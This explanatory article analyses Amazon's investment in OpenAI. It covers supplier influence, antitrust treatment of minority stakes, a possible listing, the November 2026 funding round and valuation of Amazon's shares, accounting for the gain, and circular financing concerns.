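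The best-known example is from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had no board seat and no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft's offer was credible because it had the computing power and the license that a departing team would have needed. But the employees' threat mattered at least as much, and a supplier could not count on such support in an ordinary dispute.

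Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They reported in January 2025, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, that the cloud companies had obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees, and that the developers had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, leave rivals short of computing power and skilled staff, and give the investors sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

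The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chair days later, objected to its discussion of possible future harms. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI startups and had encouraged investment across the industry. Amazon had made a similar defense to British regulators in 2024, pointing out that it had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic and that Anthropic was free to use other cloud providers.

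Amazon's OpenAI deal came a year after the FTC report but has several of the features the report describes. OpenAI promised to spend almost three times as much on Amazon's cloud as Amazon invested in OpenAI. It will also run some of its systems on Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers who tune software for one company's chips have to redo part of that work to switch to another's.

In its prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. When computing power is short, they might give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft have both invested in OpenAI. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that any supplier has done this. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about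 44% of its revenue through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, which lets those companies see its prices and commercial terms. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

Amazon's two stakes also give it an unusual interest in the competition between the companies. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI and $100 billion of value moved with them, Amazon would lose about $10.7 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain about $5.9 billion on its OpenAI shares. It would do better if Anthropic won the customers, and better still if the two companies competed less fiercely and both kept their prices high. Amazon has no obvious way to bring that about through votes. If it did favor one company, it would more likely do so by giving that company scarce chips first.

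The Amazon deal is the best evidence against strong supplier influence. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder and largest supplier, yet it could not stop OpenAI from taking $50 billion and a huge cloud contract from Microsoft's main cloud competitor. When Microsoft considered resisting, it reportedly relied on its contract rather than its 27% stake. Anthropic has committed $110 billion to Amazon and at least $121.3 billion to Google, and a developer with two large suppliers can use each as leverage in negotiations with the other. Shareholders' voting rights or the size of their stakes would not have predicted any of this. Influence seems to depend mainly on exclusive contracts and on whether a developer can get enough computing power elsewhere, and by both measures OpenAI was freer after April 2026 than before.

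### How competition authorities have treated minority stakes

The closest thing to a formal ruling on influence at OpenAI came in March 2025, when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had acquired "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy in 2019. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law, and the authority closed the case because Microsoft had not since moved up to actual control. In September 2024, the authority had cleared Amazon's early investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply.

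In the United States, merger review depends more on the kind of share. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before large purchases of voting securities, legally defined as those that let the owner vote for directors now or after conversion. Newsquawk notes that investments in AI developers have historically avoided formal merger review by using nonvoting preferred stock, though they have still attracted antitrust attention. Amazon's Series C shares might not count as voting securities either, if only Class N stock elects OpenAI's directors. But the commitment letter made Amazon's purchases conditional on regulatory approvals, so the two companies evidently thought they might need some, in the United States or abroad.

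Amazon finished buying the shares in July 2026, and no competition authority is known to have challenged the purchase since. US agencies still could, because the law lets them challenge a share purchase after it closes, even of a minority stake, if it may substantially reduce competition.

US law also forbids the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies. This may be why Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI models, have no directors at OpenAI. A board seat would add legal risk and give either company only one of about ten votes, on a board that the Foundation can replace at any time.

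### What a listing could change

OpenAI has not decided when to list. When it announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It has not published what voting rights its shares would carry after listing. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's approval right would survive the listing.

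A listing would not automatically end those powers. The Foundation would have to agree to any amendment that specifically weakened its Class N rights, after giving California's attorney general 21 days' notice. New investors might press for such a change, but stock exchanges allow companies to list with unequal voting rights. They also exempt a company from some rules on independent directors when one holder has more than half the votes in board elections. OpenAI would probably qualify for that exemption, though the memorandum requires a majority of independent directors anyway.

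Anthropic's listing shows how far a company can separate votes from ownership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything and no claim on profits. A second share lets a trust elect most of the board. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9% however many shares they buy, and issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. OpenAI could keep the Foundation in charge with a simpler structure, since Class N stock already lets the Foundation appoint every director.

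The main change for Amazon would be that its Series C shares convert into common stock. It would lose its 41% share of the separate series vote and have whatever votes OpenAI gives ordinary shareholders. OpenAI could also ask its large suppliers to accept nonvoting stock, as Anthropic did. Amazon's shares in Anthropic regain their votes if Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so it can sell voting power that it cannot use itself.

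A public filing would also settle much of the uncertainty about Amazon's position. OpenAI would have to describe the rights of each class of stock and name every holder known to own more than 5% of any class of voting shares. If Amazon is still above that threshold, the filing would list its percentage. That figure would probably be a little higher than one based on OpenAI's diluted count, because it would be calculated mainly from issued shares.

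## What Amazon's shares are worth now

Amazon's OpenAI shares are worth about $73 billion at the price new investors paid in November 2026. That is $23 billion more than Amazon paid for them. But OpenAI sold less than 1% of the company at that price, and in early December it was still looking for buyers for the rest of the round.

### The November 2026 round

Investors approached OpenAI with proposals in September, according to CNBC reporting summarized in 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI valued itself at $1.5 trillion. By the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to that price, and OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion in October, according to Dina's *OpenAI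 funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026).

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disputed the higher asking price in a television interview, saying it came from a media report and never from OpenAI, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Either way, the final price was much closer to the investors' first offer than to $1.5 trillion.

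The amount also shrank, from $30 billion to at most $20 billion in two parts. Investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Up to $9 billion more could follow.

Reports differ on how much money has arrived since. On 12 November, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On 1 December, the Financial Times put it at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). CNBC may have counted promises as well as cash. The first part of the round has closed, but the second had not closed by early December. The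 disputed $4 billion is only 0.3% of OpenAI's valuation, so it has almost no effect on Amazon's stake.

OpenAI has not named the buyers. Just before the first payment, 钛媒体 reported that a group from the United Arab Emirates, including the Abu Dhabi state investor MGX, would probably invest the most, at several billion dollars. SoftBank and Coatue, an American investment firm that already owned OpenAI shares, were each discussing investing several hundred million. Ehsan reports that SoftBank and MGX did take part. Deutscher mentions Microsoft as a possible buyer, since it had joined at least four earlier rounds. Amazon is not among the reported buyers.

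### Whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money

The $1.25 trillion is a pre-money valuation, meaning it does not include the new investment. CNBC's sources and Ehsan both describe it this way, and Friar confirmed the figure.

Friar also said that the valuation was almost 50% above March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The increase from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion is 46.7%. If the $1.25 trillion had included $20 billion of new money, the increase excluding that money would have been 44.4%, which fits her description slightly less well.

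The 46.7% figure compares OpenAI's post-money valuation in March with the pre-money valuation of its next round. This is the right comparison because the two valuations cover the same shares, apart from any that the company issued in between. Ehsan treats the figure as rough because the basis of the March valuation is unclear, but OpenAI described that valuation as post-money. In the example of Ana and Ben, the company had twelve shares worth $120 in total after Ben invested. If a third investor then put the pre-money valuation at $180, each share would have risen from $10 to $15.

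### Revaluing 72.7 million shares

OpenAI had about 1.239 billion shares after the March round. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, each share is worth about $1,009, compared with the $687.69 that Amazon paid. Amazon's 72,707,506 shares, or 5.87% of the total, are therefore worth $73.4 billion.

If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, its post-money valuation will be $1.27 trillion. The new shares will reduce Amazon's stake from 5.87% to 5.78%, which will still be worth $73.4 billion. Multiplying the new valuation by the old percentage would give $74.5 billion, which is too high because it counts some of the other investors' new money as Amazon's.

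The table compares this result with the results under the other possible assumptions. If the $1.25 trillion did include the new money, the older shares would be worth that total minus the new money.

| Meaning of $1.25 trillion | Value of the older shares | Amazon, starting from 5.87% | Amazon, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money | $1.25 trillion | $73.4 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Post-money, $11 billion raised | $1.239 trillion | $72.7 billion | $62.0 billion |
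| Post-money, $20 billion raised | $1.23 trillion | $72.2 billion | $61.5 billion |

The starting percentage changes the estimate by about $11 billion, while the choice between pre-money and post-money valuations changes it by only about $1 billion. The lower figures, which assume a 5% stake, are hard to justify. If OpenAI had the 1.454 billion shares that a 5% stake requires, the new price would be about $860 a share, only 25% more than Amazon paid. If "5%" was a loose description of 5.87%, the price is still $1,009 and the 5% column doesn't apply.

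Shares that OpenAI has issued to employees since March are a more realistic reason to lower the estimate. If the total number of shares kept growing at the previous year's pace, it was about 5.6% higher by early November. The new investors would then have paid about $955 a share, and Amazon's stake would be worth $69.5 billion. In October, Forge, the marketplace for private shares, estimated almost the same price, $954.70. A reasonable range for Amazon's stake at the November price is therefore $69 billion to $73 billion.

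Amazon sold nothing, but the asking price still affected the potential paper value of its shares. At a $1.4 trillion valuation, they would have been worth $82.2 billion. The October cut lowered that by $8.8 billion. At the investors' original $1.2 trillion, the shares would have been worth $70.4 billion.

### When Amazon can book a profit

Amazon does not revalue its OpenAI shares whenever the press reports a new valuation. US accounting rules allow a company to keep private shares on its books at cost if they have no market price. The company changes that figure when it observes an orderly (unforced) sale of the same or similar shares at a different price, and it records the difference as income. It must also write the shares down if they become worth less than the figure on its books.

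Until November, Amazon had little reason to change its $50 billion valuation of the stake. SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon all made payments in July, but their contracts had fixed the price in February, so the payments didn't show what the shares would have sold for that summer.

Amazon (2026) reported net income of $20.7 billion for the third quarter, down from $21.2 billion a year earlier. It attributed the decrease mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the earlier quarter and did not mention a gain on OpenAI in that explanation. Its operating income was $28.1 billion, so after taxes, net income was too low to include a gain about as large as the November revaluation. Elsewhere, the results list OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements and as a supplier of models for Bedrock.

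Amazon should record a gain in the fourth quarter, because investors bought OpenAI shares at a new price on 6 November. If Amazon applied the full price increase to its shares, the gain would be $23.4 billion before tax. At the 21% federal tax rate, that would add about $18 billion to net income, almost as much as Amazon earned in the third quarter.

The gain could be smaller. Amazon owns Series C preferred stock, and the November buyers may have received another series with different rights. If so, Amazon would have to estimate how much of the higher price came from those rights and exclude that part from the gain. The actual price per share could also be closer to $955 than to $1,009, and at $955 the gain would be $19.4 billion.

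Amazon will probably book a large gain on Anthropic in the same quarter because of Anthropic's stock market listing. Its fourth-quarter profit could therefore look very high for reasons that have little to do with selling groceries or cloud services, and the notes to its accounts will be more useful than the headline figure.

Amazon's gain on paper gives it no cash until it sells some of the shares or borrows against them. In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on operations and capital investment than it brought in, because of its spending on data centers and other equipment. That figure doesn't include the $50 billion for OpenAI, since Amazon's measure of free cash flow leaves out purchases of other companies' shares.

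### Microsoft's and SoftBank's methods

The same funding round can affect the profits of OpenAI's three largest corporate shareholders very differently. Microsoft uses the equity method, so its profit reflects changes in OpenAI's net assets. SoftBank follows international accounting standards and estimates the market value of its OpenAI shares every quarter, even when nobody has bought any. SoftBank can therefore record gains earlier than Amazon, but its results depend more on its own estimates.

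Ehsan reports that Microsoft's OpenAI stake added $207 million to its net income in the quarter to September 2026, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Microsoft's share of that loss would be about $3 billion, so something else must have offset it, most likely the cash that Amazon and other investors paid OpenAI in July. That cash increased the net assets behind Microsoft's stake.

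In other words, Amazon's last payment probably improved Microsoft's profit before it did anything for Amazon's own.

### Different shares at the same price

A headline valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. It assigns the same price to an employee's common share as to a new investor's preferred share, although the preferred share usually has better terms.

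Suppose Ben's two shares entitle him to get his $20 back before anyone else gets paid. If a buyer offers only $60 for the company, Ben gets $20, or $10 a share, and the other ten shares split the remaining $40, or $4 each, leaving aside any priority Ana has. His shares were therefore worth more than the others from the beginning, because they entitled him to more if the company sold for a low price. The $120 valuation doesn't reflect this difference, because it is based on his price for all twelve shares.

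Two finance professors, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, estimated the size of this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each company's shares from legal filings and used a model to value each class separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the model's estimates, and 14 were more than twice as high. Common shares alone were overstated by an average of 56%.

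Some of the terms behind these differences gave investors much more than a right to get their money back. In 30% of the companies, the newest investors had priority over all other investors. In 24% they could block a stock market listing at too low a price, and in 15% the company guaranteed them a return if it listed.

If the same 48% applied to OpenAI and to every kind of share, Amazon's $73.4 billion stake would be worth $49.6 billion, slightly less than Amazon paid. That estimate is too low because Amazon's own shares are preferred stock, which has some of the protection that makes the newest shares more valuable. The companies in the study were also far smaller than OpenAI, and the 48% is an average across companies with very different terms.

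The March valuation may have been overstated in the same way. If both rounds' valuations were overstated by the same proportion, OpenAI's shares have still risen by 47%. That increase would be misleading mainly if the November buyers received much better terms than Amazon did. OpenAI has not disclosed their terms, but it had an incentive to offer good ones. A company that struggles to find buyers can keep its headline valuation by promising them extra shares if it later lists at a lower price. OpenAI would normally have to include such a promise in its certificate of incorporation, which is public.

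### Circular financing

Critics of the March round also object that OpenAI spends investors' money on those investors' own products. Its $138 billion of cloud contracts with Amazon are one example. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced Nvidia's $30 billion investment together with an agreement to obtain more computing power from the company. Amazon and Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the round's $122 billion.

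A supplier can afford to overpay for its customer's shares if it earns the money back on sales to that customer. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 39%. At that margin, OpenAI's $138 billion would bring Amazon a profit of $53 billion, more than it paid for the shares. A customer as large as OpenAI probably negotiated lower prices, but even at half the margin, Amazon would make $27 billion. It could therefore have overpaid heavily for the shares and still done well overall, so the $687.69 a share it paid was partly for OpenAI's business as a customer.

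The objection becomes more serious if OpenAI can pay its suppliers only by raising more money. It had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites. That is more than 13 times the $50 billion of revenue it would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Amazon could lose on its shares and its cloud contract at the same time.

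Defenders of the price can point to buyers who had nothing to sell to OpenAI. About $10 billion of the March money was due to come from financial investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price as leading that part, with Coatue, Thrive Capital and Altimeter Capital also set to join. ARK's funds paid $687.69 a share, the same price as Amazon, and individuals invested about $3 billion through their banks.

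Not all of these buyers were independent. MGX is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, so it has an interest in OpenAI's spending on computing power. Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive, MGX and Coatue already owned OpenAI shares, and a higher price made those holdings look more valuable. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI more cloud services than Amazon does, also contributed some of the money outside the three largest investments. The ARK funds and the banks' clients probably had the fewest other interests, but they bought small amounts at a price others had negotiated.

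Investors with no cloud services or chips to sell also accepted the price, which is some evidence of what the shares are worth. But it is unclear what they would have paid without the $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia, which made OpenAI much less likely to run out of money. They paid the same price as the suppliers, but their judgment was not independent of the suppliers' investment.

Circular financing is a good reason to distrust $687.69 as a measure of OpenAI's worth, but it does not prove that the March valuation was too high or provide a better figure. OpenAI needs computing power, and if it can earn more from that power than the power costs, the suppliers' investments make the company more valuable.

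### How strong the November price is

The price rose by almost half in the November round, when neither Amazon nor Nvidia was among the reported buyers. The same kind of connection may still have affected that price, because the largest buyers were from the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI was negotiating at the same time for more computing capacity from that country, as Dina notes.

SoftBank had another reason to accept a high price. By investing a few hundred million dollars, it helped set a price that raised the paper value of its existing stake from about $110 billion at the March valuation to $161 billion at the November one. SoftBank may well believe the price is fair, but the fact that it bought a small number of extra shares at that price is poor evidence that it is.

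The $11 billion that OpenAI received bought about 0.9% of the company. A small group negotiated the price in private. Small transactions also set the value of large companies on stock exchanges, but there anyone can buy or sell, and millions of shares change hands. According to Faisal, an adviser to rich investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders.

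OpenAI originally sought $30 billion in the round but had received only about a third of that a month after the first payment. This suggests that the $1.25 trillion valuation was somewhat high for the amount it wanted to sell. It could probably have sold more shares at a lower price. Amazon's stake is more than six times as large as the $11 billion purchase, so Amazon could hardly have sold it all for $73 billion in November, even if OpenAI had allowed it to.

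Investors' doubts are mainly about OpenAI's finances. They complain that its accounts are opaque and that it spends cash too quickly, according to Landymore. In September, OpenAI told them its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, investors were paying 25 times annualized revenue.

The growth figures are also difficult to reconcile. Deutscher reports that the $50 billion was 77% more than a year earlier, while Friar told CNBC that OpenAI's business had grown 70% in the third quarter. If both figures measure the same thing, OpenAI grew by only about 4% in the three quarters before that. This is possible, since Greg Brockman, the company's president, has said that growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and recovered after a new model came out in June. A buyer who expects the summer's growth to continue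 will value OpenAI much more highly than one who looks at the whole year.

The $73 billion figure is a better estimate of what the shares are worth than the $50 billion Amazon paid, because it reflects a later sale. It is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Falling AI shares and the planned listing

AI companies' share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to raise money. Nvidia's shares had lost 21.4% in the month before OpenAI received the $11 billion, according to Ehsan. The causes of the fall included worries about how much AI companies were spending and about possible new regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble", Landymore reports.

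Anthropic's listing on 19 November added to OpenAI's difficulties. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO". The market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some investors had expected, which made a high price for OpenAI harder to defend. Investors who want shares in a leading AI developer can also now buy Anthropic's through any broker and sell them the next day, whereas a buyer in OpenAI's round has to wait for a listing.

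A private company's valuation usually reflects a market fall only when the company next sells shares. If OpenAI's value dropped by the same 21.4% as Nvidia's, Amazon's stake would be worth $57.7 billion, still more than the $50 billion it paid. If OpenAI's shares fell by more than 32% from the November price, the stake would be worth less than Amazon paid, and Amazon might have to write it down.

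A stock market listing would provide a more reliable price, but OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and has not set a date. Friar told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", and a month later Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Dina. Altman was talking about September 2026, so he did not rule out a listing in 2027. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027, according to Faisal. OpenAI described the November round to investors as a bridge to a listing, so if it cannot raise the round's remaining $9 billion, it may need to list sooner or accept a lower price.

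Once OpenAI's shares trade on an exchange, Amazon will revalue its stake at the market price at the end of each quarter instead of waiting for another funding round, and every rise or fall will affect its reported profit. Each $10 change in OpenAI's share price would change Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $727 million, assuming that each preferred share converts into one common share. Amazon will have to report these changes before it can sell any shares on the market. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 with a six-month lock-up, Amazon can start selling in the second half of that year at the earliest.
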